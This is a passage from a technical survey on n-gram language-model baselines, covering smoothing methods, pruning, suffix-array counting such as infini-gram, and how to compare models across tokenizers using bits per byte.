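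Katz smoothing worked best around the trigram and got worse at higher orders. Interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing improved or held steady all the way to order 20. With 100,000 words of training data, its improvement levelled off at the trigram. With the full corpus, the 5-gram model was 0.06 bits per word better than the 4-gram, a reduction in perplexity of about 4%. The 6-gram gained another 0.02 bits and the 7-gram another 0.01. Goodman considered the gains beyond the 5-gram too small to matter in practice and used 5-grams for many of his other experiments.

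A trigram baseline is reasonable for a corpus of 100,000 words but too weak for one of several hundred million. With interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing, a researcher can raise the order until perplexity on held-out text stops falling. Raising it further mainly wastes memory.

On a small corpus, making better use of the same few context words can help more than raising the order. Goodman also tried skipping models, which leave out some of the context. For example, to predict "time" in "show John a good time" when the corpus contains only "show Stan a good time", an ordinary 5-gram model has to fall back on "a good", whereas a skipping model can still use "show" and "a good" together. He combined several trigram-sized models, each using a different pair of the preceding words. On small training sets, this improved on a plain trigram model by more than raising the order to 5 did. Grouping words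 into clusters also helped most when data was scarce, with the best clustered model gaining about 0.2 bits on small training sets and 0.1 bits on the largest.

At the other extreme, *Query Language Modeling for Voice Search* (Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues) trained models on 230 billion words of Google search queries. The training data contained 97% of the trigrams and 77% of the 5-grams in new queries. Going from a trigram to a 5-gram model reduced perplexity from 132 to 108, a drop of 0.29 bits per word. A 7-gram model was four times as large as the 5-gram and no better, probably in part because few search queries are long enough to have six words before the one the model has to predict.

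More text did not always help either. When the same researchers trained a trigram model on a much larger collection that included older queries, its perplexity was 132, compared with 121 for a model trained only on the most recent 230 billion words. They suggest that people's searches had changed, or that a trigram model was too small to benefit from the extra text. The two models also had different vocabularies, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

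### The One Billion Word Benchmark

Results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same text. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) published a training corpus with a fixed test set and several baselines. Removing duplicate sentences cut the corpus from 2.9 billion words to about 0.8 billion. They also shuffled the sentences, so a model cannot gain from context outside the current sentence.

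The 5-gram models came in two sizes, one with all 1.1 billion n-grams and one with only 15 million, about 1.4% of the total.

| 5-gram model | Perplexity with 1.1 billion n-grams | Perplexity with 15 million n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 67.6 | 243.2 |
| Katz | 79.9 | 127.5 |
| Stupid Backoff | 87.9 | not reported |

Before pruning, which deletes rare or uninformative n-grams, Kneser-Ney smoothing is 0.24 bits per word better than Katz smoothing. This is close to its 0.22-bit advantage for 5-grams on the far smaller Penn Treebank. After pruning, Kneser-Ney is 0.93 bits per word worse than Katz.

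A neural model's measured advantage depends heavily on which of these baselines it is compared with. The best single neural model in the benchmark paper, which included a second component that used 9-gram features, reached a perplexity of 51.3. That is 0.40 bits better than the full Kneser-Ney model and 2.25 bits better than the pruned one, although both baselines are "Kneser-Ney 5-gram models" trained on the same text.

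### Stupid Backoff on very large corpora

Raw Stupid Backoff scores don't sum to one, so the benchmark's builders divided each score by the total over the whole vocabulary to get true probabilities. This requires a sum over about 793,000 words for every context. Stupid Backoff was still 0.38 bits per word worse than Kneser-Ney smoothing.

Stupid Backoff's reputation comes from machine translation. In 2007, Brants, Popat and colleagues trained models on up to two trillion tokens, with up to 300 billion n-grams. Their paper, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, reports that Stupid Backoff approaches the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as training data increases.

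The coverage figures suggest that this happens because a larger corpus contains more of the long sequences that a translation system looks up, and contains them more often, and smoothing methods differ little for high counts. Perplexity depends on the exact probability of every word, including rare ones, whereas a ranking of candidate translations does not. A model can therefore be nearly as good as another for translation but clearly worse as a baseline for loss.

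The computation that Kneser-Ney smoothing requires is less of an obstacle than it was in 2007. Researchers have since built an unpruned Kneser-Ney 5-gram model from 975 billion tokens of web text.

### Cutoffs and entropy pruning

The simplest way to prune a model is a count cutoff, which deletes every n-gram that occurs fewer than k times. Most long n-grams occur only once or twice, so even a low cutoff can shrink a model considerably.

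Cutoffs can break the smoothing formulas, which need the low counts. The usual estimate of the discount, n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂), is zero if the builder has already deleted the n-grams that occur once. Kneser-Ney's counts of different preceding words also depend on many rare pairs. A builder should calculate these quantities from the complete counts before applying the cutoff.

This isn't possible if the publisher of the data has already removed the rare n-grams, as Google did in its Web 1T collection of n-gram counts. Yuret (2008) found that simple implementations of standard smoothing methods use such data poorly. His method, which combines a different form of interpolation with Kneser-Ney's lower-order estimates, reduced perplexity on the Brown corpus by 31% compared with a baseline implementation of Kneser-Ney smoothing. That is a reduction of 0.54 bits per word, more than the benchmark's neural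 model gained over the full 5-gram model.

A more selective method considers how much each n-gram contributes. Stolcke (1998), in *Entropy-based Pruning of Backoff Language Models*, proposed deleting an n-gram if the shorter context predicts almost the same probability. The builder sets a threshold. The algorithm calculates how much perplexity would rise if it deleted each n-gram on its own, deletes all those below the threshold, and recalculates the backoff factors α(h). In the notation of the previous section, the main part of the loss from deleting w after h is

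p(h) · p(w | h) · log₂( p(w | h) / (α(h) · p(w | h′)) )

The full calculation also includes the effect of the new α(h) on other words. An n-gram is worth keeping if its context is common, its last word is likely in that context, and the shorter context would underestimate that word's probability.

Moderate pruning can raise perplexity only slightly. In the voice search experiments, which used Katz smoothing, cutting a 5-gram model from 12.7 billion to 1.6 billion n-grams raised perplexity from 108 to 112. The first pass of speech recognition needed much smaller models, and a trigram model pruned to 15 million n-grams had a perplexity of about 190, compared with 132 for the unpruned version.

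### Why pruning damages Kneser-Ney models more

Roark, Allauzen and Riley (2013), in *Smoothed marginal distribution constraints for language modeling*, give two reasons, both of which come from Kneser-Ney's lower-order estimates.

Entropy pruning needs p(h), the frequency of the context, and calculates it from the lower-order probabilities. In a Kneser-Ney model, these reflect how many different words a word has followed, not how often it occurs. In the previous section's example, "Francisco" makes up 0.05% of the corpus, but its lower-order probability is 1/200,000, so the algorithm underestimates the loss from deleting any pair that begins with "Francisco" by a factor of about a hundred. For "yesterday", which follows many different words, it overestimates the loss by a factor of two. It therefore deletes useful n-grams and keeps less useful ones.

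The other reason, which Roark and colleagues consider perhaps more important, would remain even if the algorithm deleted the right n-grams. Kneser-Ney smoothing can make the lower-order probability of "Francisco" tiny because the pair "San Francisco" accounts for nearly all of the word's occurrences. If pruning deletes that pair, the model must use this tiny probability to predict "Francisco" after "San". A model that falls back on ordinary word frequency would give the word a probability a hundred times higher, a difference of 6.6 bits each time it occurs. Entropy pruning would normally keep a pair as useful as "San Francisco". But when it removes 99% of a model, it also removes many rarer sequences, even though the lower-order estimates were calculated on the assumption that the model would keep them.

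Roark and colleagues reprint results from *Study on Interaction between Entropy Pruning and Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (2010) that help isolate the cause. The results come from 4-gram models trained on 128 million words of broadcast news and pruned from 31 million n-grams to about 400,000.

| Smoothing method | Full perplexity | Pruned perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Witten-Bell, backoff | 118.8 | 196.3 |
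| Absolute discounting, backoff | 120.5 | 197.3 |
| Kneser-Ney, backoff | 114.5 | 285.1 |
| Modified Kneser-Ney, backoff | 116.3 | 280.6 |
| Modified Kneser-Ney, interpolated | 112.8 | 270.7 |

Absolute discounting and Kneser-Ney smoothing differ only in the lower-order distribution. Pruning raises cross-entropy by 0.71 bits per word with absolute discounting and by 1.32 with Kneser-Ney, so the lower-order distribution probably causes the extra increase. Interpolation has little effect on this difference.

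These losses also affect applications. At 0.1% of the original model size, the choice between Katz and Kneser-Ney smoothing changed speech recognition accuracy by about 10% relative, and the voice search team chose Katz. Siivola, Hirsimaki and Virpioja (2007) had already warned about this problem in *On Growing and Pruning Kneser–Ney Smoothed N-Gram Models* and reduced it by building up a small model instead of cutting down a large one.

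In *Pruning of KN-smoothed models*, a message to users of the SRILM toolkit, Stolcke (2010) announced an option to calculate p(h) from a separate model without Kneser-Ney smoothing. This improves the choice of n-grams to delete, but the remaining lower-order estimates still assume the deleted ones are present. Roark and colleagues address that problem by pruning a model built with another smoothing method, then adjusting its lower orders to match the observed frequencies. Their method reduced both perplexity and word errors in heavily pruned models.

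For a comparison with a neural network, it is simpler not to prune. If there is only enough memory to keep about 1% of the n-grams, Katz smoothing gives a stronger baseline than standard Kneser-Ney smoothing, and the researcher should test both on held-out text.

### Settings a paper must state

A reader can judge an n-gram baseline only if the paper gives its order, smoothing method, cutoffs, pruning and tuning. Even careful papers can be ambiguous about some of these.

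The name "Kneser-Ney" covers several versions, so a paper should specify the version and the toolkit options it used. The benchmark's table lists its main baseline as interpolated Kneser-Ney, while the text calls it modified Kneser-Ney, so it isn't clear whether the model has one discount per order or three. SRILM uses the backoff version unless the user turns on interpolation, which improves modified Kneser-Ney by 0.04 bits per word on broadcast news.

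A paper should give the cutoff for each n-gram order and specify whether it is the lowest count kept or the highest count deleted. The voice search paper gives the cutoffs of its 5-gram model as 1-1-2-2-2. Under the first reading, the model includes all bigrams, but under the second it lacks every bigram that occurred once. For pruning, a paper should give the method and the number of n-grams before and after.

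A description of the tuning should name the parameters, the text used to tune them and the range of orders tried. Goodman, for instance, tuned all smoothing parameters jointly on held-out text that overlapped with neither the training nor the test set. Most of this fits into one sentence, such as "interpolated modified Kneser-Ney, order 5 chosen from 3 to 7, no cutoffs or pruning, discounts tuned on the validation set".

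## Counting contexts of any length with suffix arrays

A researcher building a table of n-grams has to choose an order in advance, and the table grows quickly with that order. Liu and colleagues estimate that the 5-gram counts for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes. Their ∞-gram model has no fixed order and counts a sequence only when a prediction needs it. It replaces the table with a suffix array, a list of all positions in the corpus sorted by the text that starts at each one.

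### Finding a count by binary search

The text "aabaca" has six suffixes, one starting at each character. In alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Suffix | Starting position | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 | c |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 | none |
| 3 | abaca | 2 | a |
| 4 | aca | 4 | b |
| 5 | baca | 3 | a |
| 6 | ca | 5 | a |

The suffix array stores only the column of starting positions (6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5), because a program can read the suffixes from the text. The last column becomes useful later in this section.

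Every occurrence of a pattern is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count the occurrences, the program only has to find the first and last matching rows. Rows 1 to 4 begin with "a", so "a" occurs 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 times. To find the last match, the program starts near the middle, at row 3, which begins with "a". It then checks row 5, which begins with "b", so the last match must be row 3 or row 4. Row 4 begins with "a", so it is the last match. Each comparison halves the number of remaining rows, so even in a list of 1.4 trillion entries the program needs only about 40 comparisons to find each end.

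Dividing one count by another gives a probability. The string "ab" occurs once, in row 3, so p(b | a) = c(ab) / c(a) = 1/4. The same list can be used to count patterns of any length.

### The infini-gram index

Liu and colleagues built the search engine Infini-gram on this idea. Its index consists of a token array and a suffix array. The token array stores each token in the corpus as a two-byte number, which allows a vocabulary of up to about 65,000 tokens, and puts a reserved marker between documents. The suffix array stores a five-byte pointer for each token. The index therefore takes seven bytes per token, regardless of how long the counted sequences are.

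For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. The token array must be in memory during sorting, so Liu and colleagues split large corpora into pieces, build a suffix array for each, and add up the counts. They combined the indexes of different corpora in the same way, for a total of 5 trillion tokens.

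The index stays on disk during use. The table shows average query times on an eight-core machine for RedPajama and the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, source code, emails and other text.

| Query | Pile, 360 billion tokens | RedPajama, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count a sequence of 2 to 1,000 tokens | 13–14 ms | 18–20 ms |
| 5-gram probability of one token | 19 ms | 30 ms |
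| ∞-gram probability of one token | 90 ms | 135 ms |
| ∞-gram probability, consecutive tokens | 12 ms | 20 ms |
| ∞-gram probabilities of all next tokens | 88 ms | 180 ms |

The length of a sequence hardly affects how long it takes to count, because the program spends most of the time reading from disk. An ∞-gram prediction takes longer than a count because the program first has to find the longest suffix of the context that occurs in the corpus. If a suffix occurs, all shorter ones do too, so the program can double the length until it finds no match, then do a binary search between the last two lengths. When it scores a document from left to right, it can start from the previous result, because the match can grow by at most one token at each step. At 20 milliseconds per token, a test set of a million tokens takes less than six hours.

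### Backing off only when the context is missing

The ∞-gram rule is:

p(w | context) = c(h w) / c(h), where h is the longest suffix of the context with c(h) > 0

The effective n is one plus the length of h. Suppose the corpus is "aabaca" and the context is "cba". The full context never occurs in the corpus, but its suffix "ba" occurs once, followed by "c". The model therefore uses "ba", has an effective n of 3, and gives "c" a probability of 1.

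Katz smoothing and Stupid Backoff, by contrast, switch to a shorter context whenever a particular next token is missing, so different next tokens can get their probabilities from different contexts. In the example, "c" would have a raw ratio of 1 after "ba", while "a", "b" and the end of the text would each have 1/4 after "a". These ratios add up to 1.75, so they need discounts to form a proper distribution. The ∞-gram rule uses the same context h for every next token. The counts of everything that followed h add up to c(h), so the probabilities sum to one without discounts.

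Because of this simplicity, the model gives "b" a probability of zero, although "b" followed "a" in one of four cases. It also gives "c" a probability of 1 because of a single occurrence. Such cases are common because the longest match is often rare. If a sequence were frequent in the corpus, it would often also occur with one more matching token.

### Agreement with human-written text

Liu and colleagues tested how often the model predicts real text. They took 50 documents from each domain of the Pile's validation set and kept up to 1,024 tokens of each, about 50,000 tokens per domain. They took the counts from 360 billion tokens of the Pile's training set, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text.

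Finding the model's top choice requires computing the probability of every possible next token, which is slow. Liu and colleagues therefore looked up only the probability of the actual next token and counted the prediction as correct if it was above 0.5. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the top choice, so the score can't exceed the model's true accuracy.

By this measure, the ∞-gram model scored 47%, as given in the first section, and the 5-gram model scored 29%. Over 90% of tokens had an effective n of at least 5, and the median was 7, so the 5-gram model usually did not use all the context that had a match in the corpus. Agreement rose with effective n and was above 75% when effective n was 16 or more. Agreement depended little on how often the longest match occurred.

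Liu and colleagues call an estimate sparse if only one token ever followed the matching context. More than half of the estimates were sparse, and 75% of those were correct, rising to over 80% when the effective n was 14 or more.

A sparse estimate gives one token a probability of 1 and all others zero, so whenever it is wrong, the actual next token has zero probability. If at least half of the estimates are sparse and a quarter of those are wrong, at least one token in eight gets zero probability. Liu and colleagues therefore report perplexity only for mixtures with neural models.

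The 47% averages over very different kinds of text, with source code and patents counting as much as ordinary prose, and it includes many easy tokens. The ∞-gram model was good at completing words that the tokenizer had split into pieces, such as "hippopotamus", and common phrases and names, such as the rest of "Trinity College" after its first piece. It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which often requires knowing a fact. Its correct predictions only partly overlapped with those of a neural network. Where Meta's Llama-2 models gave the actual token a very low probability, the ∞-gram model was still correct more than 20% of the time, and about half the time if its estimate was sparse.

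The comparison probably understates the 5-gram model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues say that the gap between their score and true accuracy is small for the ∞-gram model, which makes sense because over half of its estimates give one token a probability of 1. A 5-gram model has seen more continuations of its shorter contexts, so its probabilities are more spread out. If it gives the right token 0.4 and every other token less than 0.1, its top choice is right, but the score doesn't count it as correct.

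They also used effective n to study network-generated text. They gave each network the first 50 tokens of a document and let it continue. When the network always chose the most likely next token, its text had longer matches in the training corpus than human text did. Match lengths were closest to those of human text with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens. Larger networks produced slightly longer matches, which Liu and colleagues interpret as more memorization. Overall, agreement was similar for generated and human text.

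### How accuracy and perplexity can disagree

A score based on a threshold treats a probability of 0.51 the same as 1, and 0.49 the same as 0. Perplexity depends on the exact values and heavily penalizes a confident mistake. A model that always assigns the actual next token a probability of exactly 0.5 would score 0% under Liu and colleagues' rule, but its perplexity would be 2, far better than any real language model achieves on ordinary text.

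Two hypothetical models with the accuracies above show how this can reverse a ranking. The first gives the correct token a probability of 0.98 in 47% of cases and 0.00001 in the rest. The second gives it 0.98 in 29% of cases and 0.1 in the rest. The first model is more accurate, but its cross-entropy is 8.8 bits per token (a perplexity of about 450), compared with 2.4 bits (a perplexity of about 5) for the second.

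The agreement test is therefore good evidence that long matches help to predict the next token, but it doesn't show that the ∞-gram model would have a lower loss than a smoothed 5-gram model. A paper that compares a network's loss with n-gram statistics needs a version of the ∞-gram model with a finite loss as its baseline, and can't use the 47% instead.

### What happens when the context is capped

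In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested such a version as one of several baselines for a new neural model. They used 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. For each n, their version of infini-gram finds the longest match of up to n−1 tokens. To remove the zeros, it then mixes the result with a smoothed unigram model, which predicts each token from its overall frequency.

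The loss improved only up to n = 4. With longer contexts it got worse and then levelled off. On its own, this would suggest that counts help little beyond three tokens of context.

Das and colleagues attribute the result to the rarity of long exact matches. This can explain why the loss levels off, because when the corpus contains no longer match, the model uses the same short match and makes the same prediction. But rarity alone can't make the loss worse, since that happens only when the longer context occurs in the corpus and gives a worse prediction than the shorter one.

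An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the last three tokens of the context occurred a thousand times in training, and the actual next token followed them 30% of the time. The last seven tokens occurred only once. The capped model gives its count estimate a weight of 80% and the unigram model 20%, and the unigram probability of the next token is 0.001. An interpolated model instead blends in every context length from four to seven tokens, each with a discount of 0.75. After these four steps, 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the prediction still comes from the three-token context. The table gives the loss on this token.

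| Context used | Longest match and unigram | All orders blended |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | 2.1 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Seven tokens, same next token in training | 0.3 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Seven tokens, different next token in training | 12.3 bits | 3.4 bits |

Both models gain from the longer context if it predicts the right token. If it doesn't, the capped model discards the good three-token estimate and is left with only the unigram probability. The seven-token match would have to be right about 85% of the time to lower the capped model's average loss, but only 55% of the time to lower the blended model's. Liu and colleagues' sparse estimates were right 75% of the time. That was on a different corpus, but it suggests that the typical accuracy of long matches can be high enough to help the blended model and still too low to help the capped one.

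Two further results support this explanation. When Das and colleagues replaced the unigram model with a neural language model, the loss no longer got worse but improved and then levelled off at around n = 8. The neural model can supply a sensible probability when the long match is wrong, as the intermediate orders would. However, it is apparently a fixed-window network that itself improves as its window grows, so some of the improvement may come from the network. In Goodman's experiments, described in the previous section, interpolated Kneser-Ney models never got worse up to order 20, while Katz models, which don't blend orders, did.

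The missing intermediate orders therefore probably cause most of the worsening after n = 4. The levelling off is more likely a real limit of exact matching on a corpus of this size. Deep networks with the same windows kept improving beyond n = 8, so the longer contexts contain useful information, but exact matches rarely capture it.

Das and colleagues also tested smoothed count models, but only for n from 2 to 8, because 60% of the 8-grams in their corpus occur just once. That is a poor reason to stop at 8 if the smoothing is interpolated, because interpolated methods can handle many counts of one. For longer contexts, the comparison lacks a strong count baseline, and part of the neural model's advantage over infini-gram comes from how the researchers combined the counts.

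### Kneser-Ney smoothing without a maximum order

For Kneser-Ney smoothing, a program also has to count the different words that follow and precede each sequence, and the different word pairs that surround it. It can get all of these counts from a sorted list of suffixes. In the table for "aabaca", rows 1 to 4 begin with "a" and show that "a", "b", "c" and the end of the text can follow it. The last column of the same rows shows that "a", "b" and "c" can precede it.

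Shareghi, Petri and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Small and Exact*, calculated these numbers from a compressed suffix tree, which represents the same sorted suffixes as branching paths. Their 2015 version supported only Kneser-Ney smoothing with a single discount per order and took about five seconds per sentence, most of it spent on the surrounding pairs. In 2016 they added modified Kneser-Ney smoothing. They also stored the slowest counts in advance for sequences of up to ten words, which made queries about 2,500 times faster. They calculated discounts only up to length ten and reused those for longer sequences, because the discounts stabilize by then and very long sequences give erratic values.

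The result is an ordinary modified Kneser-Ney model whose order can be unlimited. In tests on web text, its perplexity differed by less than 0.003 from that of a model of the same order built with the KenLM toolkit. Building it from 32 gigabytes of text took 14 hours, compared with 13.5 hours for KenLM's 10-gram model and 4 hours for its 5-gram model. On a smaller corpus, queries took two to four times as long as with standard toolkits for most orders of 5 and above.

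Shareghi and colleagues trained models on web text in four languages, with 5.5 to 6.5 billion words each, and tested them on news.

| Language | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 183.8 | 154.3 | 152.5 | 152.3 |
| Spanish | 133.2 | 111.7 | 109.3 | 109.2 |
| French | 109.2 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| German | 336.6 | 292.8 | 287.8 | 287.8 |

Perplexity fell or stayed the same at every step, unlike the loss in Das and colleagues' test. Going from order 5 to unlimited order saved only 0.02 to 0.05 bits per word, though Shareghi and colleagues call the gains beyond order 5 substantial. Going from order 3 to order 5 saved 0.25 bits per word in English.

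Long contexts helped more when the training text resembled the test text. German models trained on 2.6 billion words of mostly news text gained 0.07 bits from order 5 to order 10, while those trained on twice as much web text gained 0.02. A corpus from the same source contains more of the phrases that recur in the test text. The news models also had a much lower perplexity, 152 at order 10 compared with 288. A high perplexity can therefore come from a mismatch between training and test text, and by itself is weak evidence about the method. This matters for Liu and colleagues' judgement that the perplexities of the 2015 version were too high to be practically useful.

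Better discounts can lower perplexity more than extra context does. In *Richer Interpolative Smoothing Based on Modified Kneser-Ney Language Modeling*, Shareghi, Cohn and Haffari used ten discounts per order instead of three. They trained an English model on 68 million words of European Parliament proceedings and tested it on news. With three discounts, raising the order from 5 to 10 lowered perplexity from 875 to 872. Using ten discounts lowered the 10-gram model's perplexity from 872 to 804, a reduction of 0.12 bits per word. The extra discounts made almost no difference on a test set from the same parliamentary proceedings.

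For a baseline with long contexts, a researcher can use unlimited-order Kneser-Ney smoothing with little loss of quality or increase in building time. At the word level, it will usually be only slightly better than a good 5-gram model. If a neural network beats the 5-gram model by half a bit per word, longer exact matches are unlikely to eliminate that difference.

### The sequence memoizer

In 2009, Frank Wood and colleagues introduced another smoothed model with unlimited context, the sequence memoizer, in *A Stochastic Memoizer for Sequence Data*. It extends Teh's Pitman-Yor model, which has one distribution for each context. Applied directly to unlimited contexts, Teh's model would need about N²/2 distributions for a text of N tokens, far too many to store.

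Most long contexts occur only once, and they form chains in which each adds one token to the last without any branching. Wood and colleagues set the strength parameter θ to zero, which makes it possible to replace such a chain with a single step whose discount is the product of the original discounts. For a context that occurred once, interpolation shows why. If p is the probability of the observed next token under the shorter context, two steps with discounts d₁ and d₂ give

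(1 − d₂) + d₂ · ((1 − d₁) + d₁ · p) = (1 − d₁d₂) + d₁d₂ · p

The right-hand side is one step with the discount d₁d₂, so the model only has to store the points where contexts branch or end. The number of these points grows in proportion to N, as in a suffix tree.

The formula also shows how a blended model should treat a context it has seen once. With a discount of 0.75 per token, the observed next token has a probability of at least 0.25 after one step, 0.44 after two, 0.68 after four and 0.94 after ten. Confidence grows with the length of the match, in line with Liu and colleagues' finding that agreement rises with effective n. If every discount is zero, the formula gives the observed token a probability of 1 immediately, as in the ∞-gram rule. Liu and colleagues describe their model as a special case of this kind of model.

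The memoizer is harder to fit than a Kneser-Ney model because it has to infer the number of fresh draws from each shorter context, which Kneser-Ney smoothing fixes in advance.

### Smaller indexes and what they can count

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size of the index by using an FM-index, which stores a compressed column of preceding characters and only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array. The system can reconstruct the text from these parts, so it doesn't need a separate copy.

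The FM-index searches for a pattern from its last character to its first. To count "ba" in "aabaca", it starts with the rows that begin with "a", which are rows 1 to 4. The preceding characters in those rows include one "b", so "ba" occurs once. That "b" is the first in the column of preceding characters, so the suffix it starts is the first of those beginning with "b", which is row 5. The character before row 5 is "a", so "aba" also occurs once. Each further character takes one more step.

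The index is 44% of the size of the text, about 7% of what a full suffix array would need. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text and other training data, which took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. Queries are slower than with a full suffix array. Counting a string of up to ten bytes took as long as 0.4 seconds, and counting a string of 1,000 bytes took 25 seconds on the largest corpus. At 0.4 seconds per count, a million counts would take more than four days.

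The index also works on bytes instead of tokens, so researchers who use different tokenizers can share it. However, a byte count can differ from a token count, because the string "cat" also occurs inside "category", which a tokenizer may treat as one token. Xu and colleagues offer counting and document retrieval, which they mainly apply to finding benchmark questions in web text, so a researcher would have to build the language model on top of the index.

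Neither version of infini-gram includes smoothing, but the counts are enough for a simple form of it. For each suffix h of the context up to the longest match, a researcher can calculate c(h w) / c(h), then blend the ratios using Jelinek-Mercer weights that depend on the suffix's length and count and are fitted on held-out text. Giving a small weight to a uniform distribution would remove any remaining zeros and keep the perplexity finite. At an effective n of 7, the median in Liu and colleagues' test, this takes about 14 counts per token, or 0.28 seconds on RedPajama if the counts run sequentially, so a test set of 100,000 tokens would take about eight hours.

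## Words, subwords and characters: comparing models on the same units

An n-gram model counts tokens, so its counts depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Many older n-gram models treat each word as a token, while most current neural models use subwords, which are whole common words and pieces of rarer ones. Comparing a word-level n-gram model with a subword neural model therefore gives a result that reflects differences in tokenization as well as differences between the models.

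The most common way to choose subwords is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. In the text "the then them", "t" and "h" are adjacent three times, so BPE might first create the token "th" and then merge it with "e" to create "the". The word "then" is now two tokens, "the" and "n". Rare words stay in more pieces, such as "ex|os|kel|eton" in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019). Using no merges gives a character model, and using unlimited merges gives a word model.

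### Converting perplexity to bits per byte

Splitting a text into more pieces lowers perplexity even if the total loss stays the same, as in the toy example in the first section. Many of the extra pieces are also easy to predict, such as the end of a long word after its beginning.

The solution is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The usual choice is the length of the text in bytes. Suppose a text has T tokens and B bytes, and write b = B/T for the average number of bytes per token. A model with perplexity PPL needs log₂ PPL bits per token, or T · log₂ PPL bits for the whole text. Therefore

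bits per byte = (T / B) · log₂ PPL = (log₂ PPL) / b

If software reports the loss in nats per token, dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives bits per token. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical models tested on the same text.

| Model | Perplexity | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4.32 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
| B | 12 | 3.58 | 3.5 | 1.02 |

Model B has the lower perplexity, but it is the worse model, because it needs about 7% more bits for the same text.

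Perplexity per word also works if both models use the same definition of a word. As *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) shows, researchers can calculate it from the loss per subword or per byte. If words average six bytes, including the space, models A and B have word perplexities of about 54 and 71. Bits per character is another option, but it differs from bits per byte outside plain English text, because accented letters and characters in non-Latin scripts usually take two or three bytes each.

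In the mailing-list thread *How to compare LMs training with different vocabularies?*, an SRILM user reports perplexities of 416 and 190 for two n-gram models that segmented the same test text differently. The second model's total log probability was only 1.4% closer to zero. Its perplexity was much lower mainly because that total was divided by more tokens. The reported figures imply about 36,400 tokens, compared with 32,100 for the first model. The second model made more character errors in speech recognition.

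The same thing happens with neural models. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026) compares ordinary BPE with a variant that ranks merges by a statistical score, using two small networks of equal size. The variant lowered perplexity by 26%, from 438 to 323, but lowered bits per character by only 1.2%, from 3.34 to 3.30.

The simplest way to avoid the conversion is to give both models the same tokenizer. Counts made with one tokenizer can't be used with another, so this means recounting the n-grams. Liu and colleagues had indexed the Pile with the Llama-2 tokenizer, and they had to build a second index of the same text to study GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which use a different tokenizer. Recounting takes much less computation than retraining a large network, so it usually makes sense to adapt the n-gram model to the network's tokenizer.

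### What bits per byte does not remove

Bits per byte makes two scores comparable, but the tokenizer still affects each score. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of V the same probability. Such a model scores (log₂ V) / b bits per byte, where b is the average number of bytes per token. If the tokenizer cuts text into blocks of k bytes, there are 256^k possible tokens, and the score is always 8. But BPE fills its vocabulary with strings that are common in real text. With 24,000 tokens averaging four bytes each, the untrained model would score 3.6.

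On English web text, these untrained models scored lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared ordinary BPE with SuperBPE, a version that can merge across spaces. With vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, the untrained model's score was 0.88 bits per byte lower with SuperBPE than with ordinary BPE.

Training can almost eliminate this head start. *SuperBPE* (2025) reports 0.7465 bits per byte for an 8-billion-parameter network with ordinary BPE and 0.7482 for one with SuperBPE. Weak models probably depend more on the tokenizer, because they are less able to learn the same regularities themselves. In *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024), transformers trained on artificial sequences learned little more than the overall frequency of each token. Their loss was poor on raw characters but close to the best possible on BPE tokens, because the frequent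 sequences were already in the vocabulary, where even a unigram model could use them.

A network with subword tokens may beat a character n-gram model partly because of its vocabulary, which is itself built by counting. Using the network's tokenizer for the n-gram model rules out this explanation.

Instead of using bits per byte, some researchers subtract the loss of the tokenizer's unigram model from the language model's loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the result equals the difference in bits per byte multiplied by b, so it still depends on token length. Tao and colleagues had defended this measure because its correlation with bits per character was 0.989 across their models. Most of that correlation came from differences in model size, and without them it was 0.057.

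#### The probability of a text and of one tokenization

The usual calculation also scores only one way of splitting the text. A subword model could produce "the" as one token or as "t" followed by "he", and the probability of the text is the sum over all possible splits. If the model gives the single token a probability of 0.10 and the pair 0.01, the usual loss is 3.32 bits, but the true loss is 3.18. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for scoring the sum. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, but Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, approximate it with a modest amount. This significantly improved the bits per byte of the four public models they tested.

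The standard score is therefore an upper bound on a subword model's loss but is exact for a byte model. If a subword network beats a byte-level n-gram model by the standard score, the true gap is at least as large. If it loses narrowly, summing over segmentations could reverse the result.

Predicting a single next character requires more care, because the given text may end partway through a token. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) uses an artificial language with two letters, A and B, and a tokenizer that always joins two adjacent As into one token. Only "B" can then follow the token "A", since a second A would have made the token "AA". Given the text "A", a model trained on these tokens will predict "B" with certainty, even if the language often continues with another A. To get the right probability for the next character,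 a program has to include tokens that extend past the given text, such as "AA".

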